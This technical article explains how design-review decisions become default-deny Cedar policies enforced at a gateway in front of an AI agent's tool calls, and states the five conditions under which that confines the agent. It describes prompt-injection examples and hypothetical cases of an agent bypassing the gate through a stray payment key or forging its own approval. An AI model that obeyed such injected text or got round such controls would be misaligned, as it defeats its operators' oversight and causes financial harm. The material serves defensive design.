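# Default-deny runtime policies compiled from agent design reviews: what the approach can and cannot guarantee

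## Agents, design reviews and default-deny rules

A default-deny runtime policy for an AI agent is a set of machine-readable rules. A separate program checks each action the agent proposes against these rules and refuses any action that no rule permits. An organisation can derive the rules from a design review, in which people decide before deployment what the agent may do and write down their decisions. The policy confines the agent to what the reviewers approved only if several conditions hold, including that the rules match what the reviewers meant and that the agent cannot bypass the program.

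### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other software. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers from OpenAI, which sells agents, uses the example of an invoice to compare agents with employees and conventional software. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and, if a detail looks odd, asks someone about it. Conventional software applies fixed validation rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing.

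Suppose the agent finds that a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse. The agent may infer that renewing it is part of the job and try to pay. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a host, the program that runs around it. The host describes the available tools to the model, and the model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as "ProcessRefund" with an order number and an amount of 80 dollars. The host runs the function and returns the result, which the model can use to choose its next step. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat every tool call, even one that only reads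 data, as a matter for authorization. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools.

A model's tool call has no effect on the outside world until the host runs it, so another program can intervene before then.

Developers can also try to set limits earlier, in the prompt, with a sentence such as "never refund more than 500 dollars". But the model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the customer's message and the results of earlier tool calls. Language models do not reliably separate commands from data, according to the Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can therefore try to override the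 developer's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A model can also get the limit wrong without an attack.

An instruction in the prompt may well improve the model's behaviour, but it does not block any action. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a coding agent fixing a bug in a private repository, where a file contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense" in this case and relies on the repository's own rules to stop the unsafe change. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but it cannot merge its proposal into the product.

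### The design review and its record

"Design review" here means the work that OpenAI's guide divides among threat models, tool inventories and approval rules. Reviewers start with the authorized task and ask what the agent needs to do it. They then ask what could influence the agent, what it could access, and what effects it could cause before anyone else has to make a decision.

The table shows what a short review record might contain for an invented customer-service agent at an online shop. Each statement is numbered so that people can cite it.

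| Item | What the reviewers settle | Statement in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task the agent has authority to do | R1. The agent answers questions about orders and issues refunds. |
| Tools | Which functions it may call | R2. It may call LookUpOrder, ProcessRefund and SendMessage. |
| Data | Which records it may read or change | R3. It may read only the orders of the customer it is serving. |
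| Destinations | Where information may go | R4. It may send messages only to that customer's registered address. |
| Approvals | Which actions wait for a person | R5. A refund of 500 dollars or more needs a supervisor's approval. |
| Threats | What could mislead or misuse the agent | R6. Customer messages may contain hidden instructions. |

Approving a whole service is too coarse a decision for a design review record. Searching support tickets carries a different risk from changing them, so OpenAI recommends that reviewers see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination as well as the service's name. Combinations of tools need their own review, because an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages to outsiders could leak that data, even though each tool may be acceptable on its own.

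Under the guide, each agent should also have an accountable owner and a list of changes that trigger a new review, such as new tools, wider data access or a different execution environment. Without those triggers, the review record can go out of date as the agent changes.

### Two defaults

No review covers everything, because the agent's surroundings keep changing. Suppose that three weeks after the review, a software update adds a fourth tool, ExportCustomerList, to the shop's agent. The reviewers haven't considered this tool, and there is no rule for it.

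Under default-allow, the agent can do anything the rules don't forbid, so it can export the customer list as soon as the update arrives. Default-deny blocks every action the rules don't permit, and the new tool stays unusable until somebody reviews it and writes a rule for it. OpenAI recommends default-deny for updates like this, which may give a read-only connector the ability to write. It advises keeping the new write path closed until its owner has reviewed it.

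If reviewers overlook an action, a default-allow policy will permit it even if it is harmful. A default-deny policy will block it, and if the reviewers would have approved the action, this is a false denial that interrupts legitimate work.

A product's name does not show which default is in force. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Hong Kong college's repost of an AWS tutorial, starts with an engine that denies everything by default. Its first rule then permits every user to call every tool behind the gateway, and a second rule forbids policyholders from calling one tool, which summarizes insurance claims. The engine still denies by default, but the first rule allows almost every call, including calls to tools added later.

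### The gate and its policy language

The gate is the program between the agent and its tools. It receives a proposed call, identifies the caller, action and arguments, and gets a decision from the policy. It then forwards or blocks the call. Different pieces of software can make the decision and enforce it. In AWS's commercial product, rules written in a language called Cedar determine the decision, and a service called AgentCore Gateway enforces it. This separation lets engineers test the rules without running the agent. It also means that a correct decision has no effect if the call bypasses the gate, and AWS claims enforcement only for traffic that passes through its gateway.

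Cedar, an open-source authorization language developed by AWS, denies requests by default, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so its policies are quick to evaluate and can be analyzed mathematically. Penligent, a security vendor, identifies Rego as the logic language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. Rego does a similar job to Cedar, but it doesn't have default denial built in the same way, so policy authors normally write the default on a separate line.

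AWS illustrates Cedar with two refund rules. One permits refunds below 500 dollars, and the other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. An 80-dollar refund on last week's order matches only the permission, so Cedar allows it. The same refund on a four-month-old order matches both rules, and Cedar denies it because a prohibition overrides a permission. A 700-dollar refund on a recent order matches neither rule, so Cedar denies it by default. The sequence in which Cedar reads the rules does not affect the decision, and identical requests always get the same answer.

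A gate checks authorization, meaning whether the party making a request may take that particular action. Passwords and access keys are for authentication, which only establishes who is making the request. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request, as the invoice agent did when it tried to renew the subscription.

### Origins in computer security

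These ideas are half a century older than language-model agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that several people share, three of which are the most relevant here.

- *Fail-safe defaults* means that access decisions rest on permission, and that the absence of a permission means no access. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965.
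- *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- *Least privilege* means that each program and each user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires.

Their case for the first principle depends on which mistakes people notice. If the designer of a scheme that lists permissions makes an error, the scheme tends to refuse something it should have allowed, and a user soon complains. An error in a scheme that lists prohibitions tends to allow something it should have refused, and normal use may never reveal it. The argument also applies to agents, but it relies on somebody noticing the refusal. An unattended agent may try another tool where a frustrated employee would have called the help desk, so its refusals have to be reported where a person will read them.

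Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that a user who must translate his protection needs into a radically different specification language "will make errors". Turning a review record into policy rules is such a translation. They offered all eight principles as warnings and did not claim that following them makes a system secure.

### A precedent from network devices

Network engineers have a standard way to turn a declared design into access rules. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 8520, defines it for devices with a narrow purpose, such as light bulbs and printers. The rationale is that a light bulb exists to light a room and needs to contact perhaps one control service, so all its other network traffic is unwanted.

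The manufacturer writes a file that lists the communications the device needs. When the device connects, it sends the file's web address. A management program on the local network fetches the file, checks its signature, and may prompt the administrator for permission. It then converts general terms such as "devices of the same manufacturer" into settings for that network, and configures the nearest switch to apply them. When the device disconnects, the program removes those settings.

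The standard blocks any traffic that the manufacturer's file does not list: "Anything not explicitly permitted is denied." The next line makes an exception for the local services that look up internet names (DNS) and set clocks (NTP). Devices may exchange traffic with these by default because they commonly depend on them, though a manufacturer can block this traffic with an explicit rule. Anyone reading only the manufacturer's list would miss these two default permissions.

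The parallel with agents has limits. A manufacturer's statement about its own product is not an independent review, and the standard controls which machines may communicate without checking what they request from each other. Lear and colleagues aim mainly to protect the device from others, whereas a gate on an agent mainly guards against the agent's own actions. They also call the files "not directives, but suggestions", because the local administrator makes the final decision and may ignore a file.

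The scheme excludes general-purpose computers because no manufacturer can foresee how people will use them. It also excludes single-use devices that communicate very broadly. An agent with three tools for handling refunds is like a simple device such as a light bulb, and its reviewers can plausibly list everything it needs. A coding agent that may run any command on a machine is much closer to a general-purpose computer, and a list of permitted actions for it will be either very long or very loose.

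### Practice in late 2026

In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reported on advice from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS. According to the advice, default-deny at the point of tool invocation is the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents, and "the model is never the control." A policy engine should evaluate each tool call based on what the call touches and what could go wrong, and Cedar and Open Policy Agent are named as ways to do this at scale. Under the advice, high-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is.

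The authors have a commercial interest in this advice. Gee Rittenhouse, who wrote it with Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS security specialists, oversees several AWS security products. AWS created Cedar and sells a gateway that applies it. *Agentic security*, AWS's announcement of the work, recommends three AWS products by name, and the SANS Institute marks sessions at the accompanying event as sponsored by AWS, Google or Microsoft. This does not make the advice wrong, and Open Policy Agent is not an AWS product. But the ranking is a professional judgement, and Help Net Security reports no experiment comparing default-deny with other patterns. AWS's announcement does not mention default-deny and focuses on identity, detection and response.

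The number of organisations that follow such advice is harder to establish. Williams (2026), in *AI Beyond Prompts*, cites a SANS survey in which 74% of organisations ran agents that need their own credentials. Help Net Security repeats McKinsey figures in which 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have governance for it. Neither set of figures measures how many agents run behind a gate, let alone one whose rules come from a design review.

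Official standards for securing agents are at an early stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, was still asking industry how to secure agents, according to AWS's summary of its reply. NIST's established catalogue of security controls does include default deny for network traffic, worded as "deny all, permit by exception" in the copy reproduced in Tenable's *DENY BY DEFAULT / ALLOW BY EXCEPTION*. For tool calls, a review of 89 sources by Surapani and colleagues, which excluded vendor marketing, found few documented deployments in which a person could reliably trace an agent's actions to whoever delegated them, keep those actions within what was delegated, and contest them afterwards. The review names runtime enforcement as one of the two main remaining gaps.

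## How a reviewed design becomes a policy

Compilation turns the statements in a review record into rules that a gate can apply to a tool call. Some of this work is mechanical, and some of it needs a decision from a person. A small example shows which is which. An online shop has a refund agent with three tools: it can look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. This agent is narrower than the shop agent in the earlier table and has its own review record, so from here on R1 to R6 mean these six statements:

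- R1. The agent reads only the signed-in customer's orders.
- R2. It refunds at most 100 dollars per order in total, and more needs a supervisor.
- R3. It emails only the address on file.
- R4. No email contains another customer's data.
- R5. It refunds only justified complaints.
- R6. It answers every complaint within a day.

The agent is invented, but its rules use Cedar's published syntax and the naming scheme of AgentCore, the AWS service whose gateway applies Cedar policies.

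### Tools and vocabulary

The drafter, the person who writes the policy, starts with a list of the tools and their arguments.

| Tool | Arguments the model fills in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| look_up_order | customer_id, order_id | Returns the order's details |
| issue_refund | customer_id, order_id, amount_cents | Pays money back |
| send_email | recipient, subject, body, optional cc | Sends a message |

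The arguments matter as much as the names, because the gate can only compare values it has. If look_up_order took only an order number, the gate would have no customer number to check, and the shop would have to change the tool before anyone could write a rule for R1. The healthcare agent in AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* has this problem. Its tool for reading patient records takes a patient number, but its booking tool takes only a date and time, so no rule on the booking tool's arguments can establish whose appointment the agent is making.

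The email tool's optional cc field is easy to miss. A rule that checks only the recipient would let the agent copy the message to anyone.

Next, the drafter replaces the reviewers' terms, such as "customer" and "address on file", with the exact names the gate uses. AgentCore generates these names from the tools' descriptions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action, and its arguments become fields of an object called context.input. The claims in a user's sign-in token, such as a customer number or an email address, become tags on the principal, Cedar's word for whoever makes the request. Policy authors cannot define new kinds of entity, so a policy can refer to a "supervisor" only if a claim or an argument identifies one.

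The sign-in method also affects which rules are possible. Callers have tags only when the gateway uses OAuth, a protocol that issues tokens with such claims. Callers who sign in through AWS's account system have an account identifier but no tags, so R1 could not take the form shown below.

R1 compares two customer numbers from different sources. The model supplies the number in the tool call, and may have taken it from a hidden instruction in a message. The number in the token comes from the sign-in system, and the model can't alter it, as AWS points out about a similar rule for customer discounts.

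This comparison works only if the shop never reassigns a customer's number. Cedar's documentation warns against reusing identifiers, because Cedar cannot distinguish the new holder from the old one. If the shop gave a departed customer's number to someone new, the R1 rule would let the agent show that person the departed customer's orders.

A limit on an amount of money must use the same unit as the tool it applies to. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and its decimals have at most four places, according to AWS's *Limitations*. The refund tool here takes whole cents, so a limit of 100 dollars is written as 10,000. A drafter who wrote 100 would limit refunds to one dollar, and the shop would soon get complaints. The opposite mistake, a limit of 10,000 on a tool that counts in dollars, might go unnoticed until someone lost money.

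### Extracting rules and binding them to tools

A statement can contain several requirements, so the drafter separates them before translating. R2 sets a cap of 100 dollars, applies the cap to the order's total, and exempts refunds that a supervisor approves. The other statements each contain one requirement.

The drafter then tries to bind each requirement to a tool. R1 applies to look_up_order, R2 to issue_refund and R3 to send_email. R4 also concerns send_email, but no argument identifies the people whose data appears in the body. R5 concerns issue_refund, but no field records whether a complaint is justified. R6 can't be bound to a tool call because it requires the agent to do something, and a gate can only permit or refuse what the agent proposes.

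Binding also reveals a gap in the record. R1 limits whose orders the agent may read, but none of the six statements limits whose orders it may refund, so a literal translation of R2 would let the agent refund another customer's order. The drafter shouldn't decide alone how much authority the agent has. Suppose the reviewers confirm that the agent may refund only the signed-in customer's orders, and add a note to R2 saying so.

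### The Cedar rules

A Cedar policy begins with "permit" or "forbid", followed by the principal, action and resource in parentheses. "When" and "unless" clauses add conditions. In AgentCore, the resource is the gateway, and "shop-gateway-arn" stands here for its full identifier.

The rule for R1 permits a lookup when the two customer numbers agree:

```
@source("R1")
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
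  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___look_up_order",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway-arn"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.customer_id == principal.getTag("customer_id")
};
```

The rule for R2 adds a limit on the amount:

```
@source("R2, limit per call only")
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
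  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway-arn"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.customer_id == principal.getTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

The rule for R3 compares the recipient with the email address in the token and rejects any call that uses the cc field:

```
@source("R3")
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
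  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway-arn"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("email") &&
  context.input.recipient == principal.getTag("email")
}
unless { context.input has cc };
```

The R3 rule assumes that the address in the token is the address on file. If the shop keeps the two in separate systems, a customer who updates only one of them will stop receiving emails from the agent.

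The Cedar rule for R2 enforces only part of R2. Plain Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so two refunds of 100 dollars on the same order both pass. The rule also omits the supervisor's exception, so the gate blocks a refund of 120 dollars and a supervisor has to pay it through another system. AWS now also offers Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, that history covers one session and at most 24 hours, so it doesn't provide a lifetime refund total for an order.

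The R2 rule adds a lower bound of zero that is not in the record. Without it, the rule would also allow negative amounts, since they are below 100 dollars, and what the tool does with a negative amount depends on its code. The refund rule in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* has only an upper limit.

Permits can only add to what an agent may do, so the three permits above would have no effect if the policy engine also held a rule permitting every call to the gateway. The drafter therefore has to check what other rules are in force. A separate "forbid" rule for refunds above 10,000 cents would be more reliable, because it would still apply if someone later added a broader permit. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends "forbid" for restrictions that nobody should be able to override.

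The line beginning with "@source" is an annotation, a label that Cedar stores with the policy. It lets a reader trace each rule to a statement in the record. Cedar ignores annotations when it makes a decision, so a wrong label causes no error. If somebody later raises the refund limit without changing the label, a reader will still trace the rule to R2.

### The list of what stays uncompiled

The drafter also provides a list of the requirements the policy does not enforce. Without this list, a reader who sees three working rules may assume that the gate enforces every requirement in the record.

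| Requirement | Status | A control the shop could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| R2, total per order and supervisor's approval | Not compiled | A running total inside the refund system |
| R4, no other customer's data in emails | Not compiled | Fixed email templates, or a content check |
| R5, only justified complaints | Not compiled | Staff who review a sample of refunds |
| R6, an answer within a day | Not compiled | An alert for unanswered complaints |

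AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the owner of such a requirement three options: rewriting it, moving it to a different control, or leaving it to people. Any of these may be reasonable, as long as someone chooses before the agent goes live.

### Approval and deployment

The approver should be someone who knows what the reviewers meant, such as the agent's accountable owner. This person compares each rule with its statement and decides whether the agent may run with other controls covering the requirements that were not compiled. Software can check that a rule is well formed but can miss small errors of meaning. In AWS's healthcare sample, a rule meant to block requests outside 9 am to 9 pm does so only if the hour is below 9 or above 21. At 9:30 pm the hour is still 21, so the rule does not block the request.

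Deployment on AgentCore takes two rounds because a rule that names an action must also name the gateway, which has no identifier until it is created. In AWS's tutorial, the developer first deploys the gateway with an empty policy engine set to enforce, then adds the rules and deploys again. An empty set of Cedar policies denies everything, so the agent can't use its tools until the second deployment.

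Before the second deployment takes effect, AgentCore checks the rules against a schema and analyzes their logic. By default, it rejects a policy if either check produces a finding. A developer can turn off the logic analysis and keep only the schema check, but AWS advises fixing the policy instead for production use. A team can also start in log-only mode, in which the gateway records the calls it would have refused but lets them through. This helps the team find false denials, but the rules don't block any calls until someone changes the mode.

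Once the rules are in force, they also affect which tools the gateway shows the model. When the agent asks for a list of its tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would always deny. If an update added a tool for exporting the customer list, the gateway would not show it to the model until somebody wrote a rule permitting it.

### Two calls at the gate

Customer C-1041 signs in and complains that the lamp in order A-77 arrived broken. The model proposes a call to issue_refund with customer C-1041, order A-77 and 8,000 cents. The gateway turns the call into a Cedar request. The principal is the signed-in user, with the customer number and email address from the token as tags. The action is Shop___issue_refund, the resource is the gateway, and the three arguments are in context.input.

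Cedar then evaluates the policies. The R1 and R3 rules name other actions, so they don't match. In the R2 rule, the action matches, the customer numbers agree, and 8,000 is between zero and 10,000. One permit matches and no "forbid" rule does, so Cedar allows the call. The gateway forwards it, and the refund system pays out 80 dollars.

In the next message, the same customer asks the model to look up order B-12 for customer C-2093. The model proposes a look_up_order call with those two numbers. The token still contains C-1041, so the condition in the R1 rule is false. No other permit covers lookups, so Cedar denies the call by default and the order system never receives it.

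AWS reports the same two outcomes for its healthcare agent. A patient's request for their own record succeeded and a request for another patient's record failed, although both used the same agent code, model and tool.

A message could instead request order B-12 under the customer's own number, C-1041. The two customer numbers would then match, so the gate would permit the lookup even though the order belongs to someone else. Only the tool can catch this, by checking that the order belongs to that customer. The R1 rule therefore enforces R1 only if the tool makes this check.

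### What published pipelines start from

Several published systems automate parts of this work. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) starts from product requirements, technical design documents and prompts in application source code, all of which a development team has already written. The two researchers, from the data-storage company Pure Storage, took this material from two internal production systems, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, where staff handle alerts about possible attacks.

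AgentCore's authoring service generates policies from plain-language rules and the schema of the gateway's tools. It first handled short descriptions such as "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars". The newer version, which writes Dogwood, also accepts whole policy documents. AWS's example is a set of rules that a bank's compliance team wrote for its human staff. AWS advises users to remove rationale and background before submitting a document. A design review record usually contains a lot of both, so someone would have to edit it first.

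Dynamo AI sells AgentWarden, which begins with an evaluation of the agent. *Build-Time Flow* lists four inputs: an inventory of tools, labels for what each tool can do, records of what the agent did in real or representative sessions, and the context in which the agent is used. This is the closest of the three to a design review. The information here about AgentWarden comes from the vendor's own description, which includes no measurements of how well the product works.

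| System | Input | Output | Point of human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kholkar and Ahuja | Design documents, prompts from code | Prompts for a classifier | After the system has written the prompts |
| AgentCore | Plain-language rules, tool schema | Cedar or Dogwood rules | When someone creates a policy from a generated draft |
| AgentWarden | Tool inventory, session records, context of use | A policy package for one runtime | Before compilation, with a confirmation at deployment |

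None of the three systems takes a formal design review as its input. Design documents describe what developers intended to build, which reviewers may have cut back. Records of past sessions show what an agent did, but not whether it was authorized to do it. Results from these systems therefore apply to a review record only by analogy. Short numbered statements could be easier to translate than a long design document, but none of the three vendors or research teams has tested this.

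### Rules and classifiers as outputs

Kholkar and Ahuja's system works in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the documents and copies out each sentence that contains a security requirement. It sorts the sentences into four classes: acceptable inputs, inputs to reject, correct outputs and forbidden outputs. A second model checks the result, and the system links each requirement to any examples in the documents. Kholkar and Ahuja call the resulting structure a policy tree.

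They compared these trees with lists written by security engineers. The best of the four models in their table, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the requirements for the human resources system and 19.4% for the security system. The other three found between 2.8% and 17.8%. On inputs that the system should reject, o1 scored zero in both applications. The test covered only two applications, and the models are now old, so current ones may do much better.

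The extraction prompt instructs the model to leave out any instruction that fits none of the four classes, so the model could drop a statement like R6 without recording it. AWS's newer service handles this better because it splits a document into single rules and returns those it cannot express in a separate list next to the policies.

In the second stage, Kholkar and Ahuja turn the policy tree into prompts for a classifier. The prompt contains the rules and some examples, and it asks a language model to label a piece of text as in or out of bounds. The system blocks whatever the model labels as out of bounds and allows the rest. The authors tested this on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application:

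| Model | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

Even the best result gets roughly 27 of every 100 labels wrong. The figures do not separate harmful text that the system let through from legitimate text that it blocked, which are very different errors for a security control. Kholkar and Ahuja regard this accuracy as useful for a first line of defence that flags ambiguous cases for people, which seems fair if other controls back it up.

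They also call the system a "default-deny" guardrail, but it works differently from Cedar, which refuses a call unless a written condition is true. The classifier admits any text that a model labels acceptable, so one wrong label is enough to let an unacceptable text through.

The step from label to action is deterministic, since "out of bounds" always leads to a block unless an engineer configures it otherwise, but a model chooses the label. The model receives the rules and the text it is classifying in the same prompt, so a change of wording can change the label, and an attacker can put instructions to the model in that text. Engineers could configure the model to give the same answer to the same text every time, but they still would not know how it would label a text they had not tested. The R1 rule, by contrast, makes the same comparison for every customer number, including untested ones.

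Classifiers can read the body of an email, which the Cedar rules above cannot, so they are a candidate for R4. AWS combines the two approaches in a rule that refuses a bank dispute if a content check finds a US Social Security number in the description with a confidence of at least 0.2. The rule applies the 0.2 threshold exactly, but the confidence score is an estimate.

AgentCore uses a language model to draft Cedar policies. Cedar checks each draft against the tool schema, and a mathematical analysis then checks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions. If the analysis finds such a rule, the result is used to correct the draft. AWS says this loop "significantly improves" accuracy but gives no figures.

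The user still has to do part of the translation. Under AWS's instructions, users must replace "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" with a rule that gives a number. They must also supply the names of any custom claims. For R3, the drafter would have to explain that "the address on file" means the email claim in the token, and working that out is most of the thinking the translation requires.

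### Where a person approves

In Kholkar and Ahuja's system, security engineers review the finished prompts and can approve them, reject them or request changes. They requested changes to both policies in the study and deployed them after minimal edits. A rejection sends the work back to the source documents, but a requested change alters only the prompt. The policy tree, which links each rule to its source, then no longer matches the prompt that runs.

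AgentCore treats generated policies as drafts. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes them after seven days unless someone creates a policy from them. The document also recommends human review and a trial in log-only mode. But in the tutorial, one developer generates a rule with a single command and activates it with the next deployment. An organisation that wants a second person to approve the translation has to arrange that itself.

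AgentWarden's main review comes before compilation. According to Dynamo AI's *Policy Workflow*, people can disable a proposed control, narrow it, or change its effect from allowing an action to blocking it or requesting approval. Each control keeps a link to the finding that prompted it. The compiler then produces a package for a particular runtime, the software in which the agent operates, and warns when that runtime cannot enforce a control. This warning can come after reviewers have approved the control, even though the draft already raises the question of enforceability. The team must then go back to the reviewers, or it will deploy a weaker policy than they approved.

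## The guarantee and the conditions it rests on

The shop wants its rules and gateway to ensure that the agent's actions take effect only if the review approved them. They guarantee this if five conditions hold. None of the conditions concerns the model's training or intentions, so the guarantee also holds when a prompt injection has manipulated the agent.

### The argument

Each case in the table assumes that the other four conditions hold.

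| Condition | What it requires | A case in which it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The policy permits nothing that the review did not approve. | The drafter types 100000 instead of 10000 in the R2 rule, and the agent refunds 800 dollars without a supervisor. |
| Coverage | Every action with an effect passes through the gate. | The agent finds a forgotten payment key and sends a 400-dollar refund straight to the payment company. |
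| Accurate facts | What the gate reads matches what the action does. | The refund tool adds postage to the amount in the call, so a call for 95 dollars pays out 110. |
| Integrity | The agent cannot alter the gate, the policy or the records the gate reads. | The gate looks up supervisors' approvals in a table the agent can edit, and the agent enters one for its own 300-dollar refund. |
| Operation | The gate blocks what the policy refuses, fails closed (refuses everything when it breaks), and applies the approved policy to the reviewed agent and tools. | The gateway is still in log-only mode after a trial, so it logs a 400-dollar refund as a refusal and lets it through. |

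The integrity case assumes the shop has added the supervisor's exception to the R2 rule. If a staff member changes the policy by mistake, that counts under operation, because integrity covers only what the agent can alter.

To prove the result, take any refund that a customer has received and trace it back.

1. By coverage, the refund passed through the gate before it took effect.
2. By operation, the gate let it through only because the approved policy permitted the request.
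3. By integrity, the agent had not changed the rules or the records behind that decision.
4. By accurate facts, the request described the refund that the shop actually paid, so the policy permits this refund and not just one that looks like it.
5. By translation, the review approved whatever the policy permits, so it approved this refund.

The same steps work for any other action. If a condition fails, an unapproved action becomes possible but not certain. For instance, the agent may never find the payment key, but the shop is then relying on luck or the agent's good behaviour.

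By this standard, the shop's policy fails the translation condition. It permits two refunds of 100 dollars on the same order, which R2 does not approve, and it doesn't check whether a complaint is justified, as R5 requires. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim for this shop, such as that no single refund exceeds 100 dollars and no email goes to an address other than the one in the customer's token. Any statement of the guarantee has to include a list of the requirements that were not compiled into the policy.

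### Policies with memory

Similar reasoning works for a policy that depends on earlier actions, such as a cap on the total refunded per order. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves such a result for agents that test websites for security flaws. The paper starts from an engagement letter, in which a client states which sites the agent may probe, by which methods and with how many requests. Such a letter is closer to a review record than a product document is, but it authorizes a job and does not record an examination of the agent.

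The proof is by induction on the sequence of actions the agent proposes. An empty history complies with the policy. Suppose the history so far complies. If the monitor refuses the next action, the history stays the same. If the monitor allows the action, it has checked that the action complies given that history, so the longer history complies too. For example, with a limit of 10,000 requests, the monitor allows the 10,000th and refuses the next one.

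The induction does not depend on why the agent proposes an action. In one example, a web page contains hidden text telling the agent to send its findings to an attacker's site. If the agent obeys, it proposes a request to an address outside the permitted scope, and the monitor refuses it.

David and colleagues checked the core of their proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Lean cannot verify that a real deployment meets the proof's assumptions. Whoever runs the system must establish that each effect appears as a correctly described event, that the monitor receives the event before the effect occurs, and that nobody has compromised the monitor. The theorem does not cover mistakes in writing the policy.

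Memory gives an attacker another target. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), policies that use history can depend on content that an attacker is able to write into the record of past events.

### The same conditions in other work

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is an older form of the coverage condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act except through the gate. That depends on everything the agent can reach, so inspecting the gate alone cannot establish it.

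*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) takes three criteria from Anderson's 1972 work on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to a protected resource, and applies them to agents. Nothing may bypass the monitor, the programs it governs may not modify it, and it must be small and simple enough for people to show that it is correct. These criteria correspond to coverage, integrity and part of operation. They don't address whether the policy is right, a point that *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes about reference monitors in general. That paper assumes that each deployment provides complete mediation and protects the checking program.

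Accurate facts can be hard to obtain when a tool's effect is uncertain. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) then requires the system to either assume a safe upper bound or reject the request. If the shop's refund tool may add up to 15 dollars in postage, the gate could treat a 95-dollar call as a 110-dollar payment and refuse it.

Even when a gate is largely verified, people still have to translate the task's requirements into policy rules. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language whose core checks have proofs in Lean. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. An early version of the policy required the text to be public but didn't say where it had to come from, so the monitor would also have let the agent send Alice unrelated public text. The monitor applied the policy correctly,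 but the policy lacked a rule that the task needed.

### How the risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 25%, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the conditions only fail together, for example because one rushed team did all the work, the chance is 5%.

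These are chances that the argument stops applying, and the chance of actual harm may be much lower. Perfecting only one condition achieves little. A flawless translation, for example, would only lower the upper limit from 25% to 20%. To lower it to 5%, the shop would have to reduce every condition's chance of failure to about 1%.

### Conditional and unconditional guarantees

Some guarantees need fewer of these conditions than others. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) distinguish two guarantees for a gateway that tries to confine an agent to its user's current request. The gateway has a fixed policy for the agent, and for each request it also derives a certificate, a short-lived record of the actions, resources and amounts the request justifies. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a proposed entry of 2,350 should fail the gateway's check.

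Zhu and Wang start from a user's request rather than a design review, so their results apply here only by analogy. The certificate corresponds to a compiled policy, and the request corresponds to a review record.

The approach unconditionally guarantees that the certificate can never widen the agent's authority. The gateway accepts a call only if the fixed policy and the certificate both allow it, so even a badly wrong certificate cannot let through a call that the fixed policy refuses. The guarantee is unconditional in the sense that it doesn't depend on the certificate being right, but it still assumes that every call passes through the gateway and that nobody has compromised the gateway.

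The conditional guarantee is that every executed action stays within what the user asked for. It holds only if the certificate allows no more than the request did (translation), the tool does no more than the gateway estimated (accurate facts), and every call passes through the gateway (coverage). If the certificate or the estimate is wrong, only the unconditional guarantee still holds.

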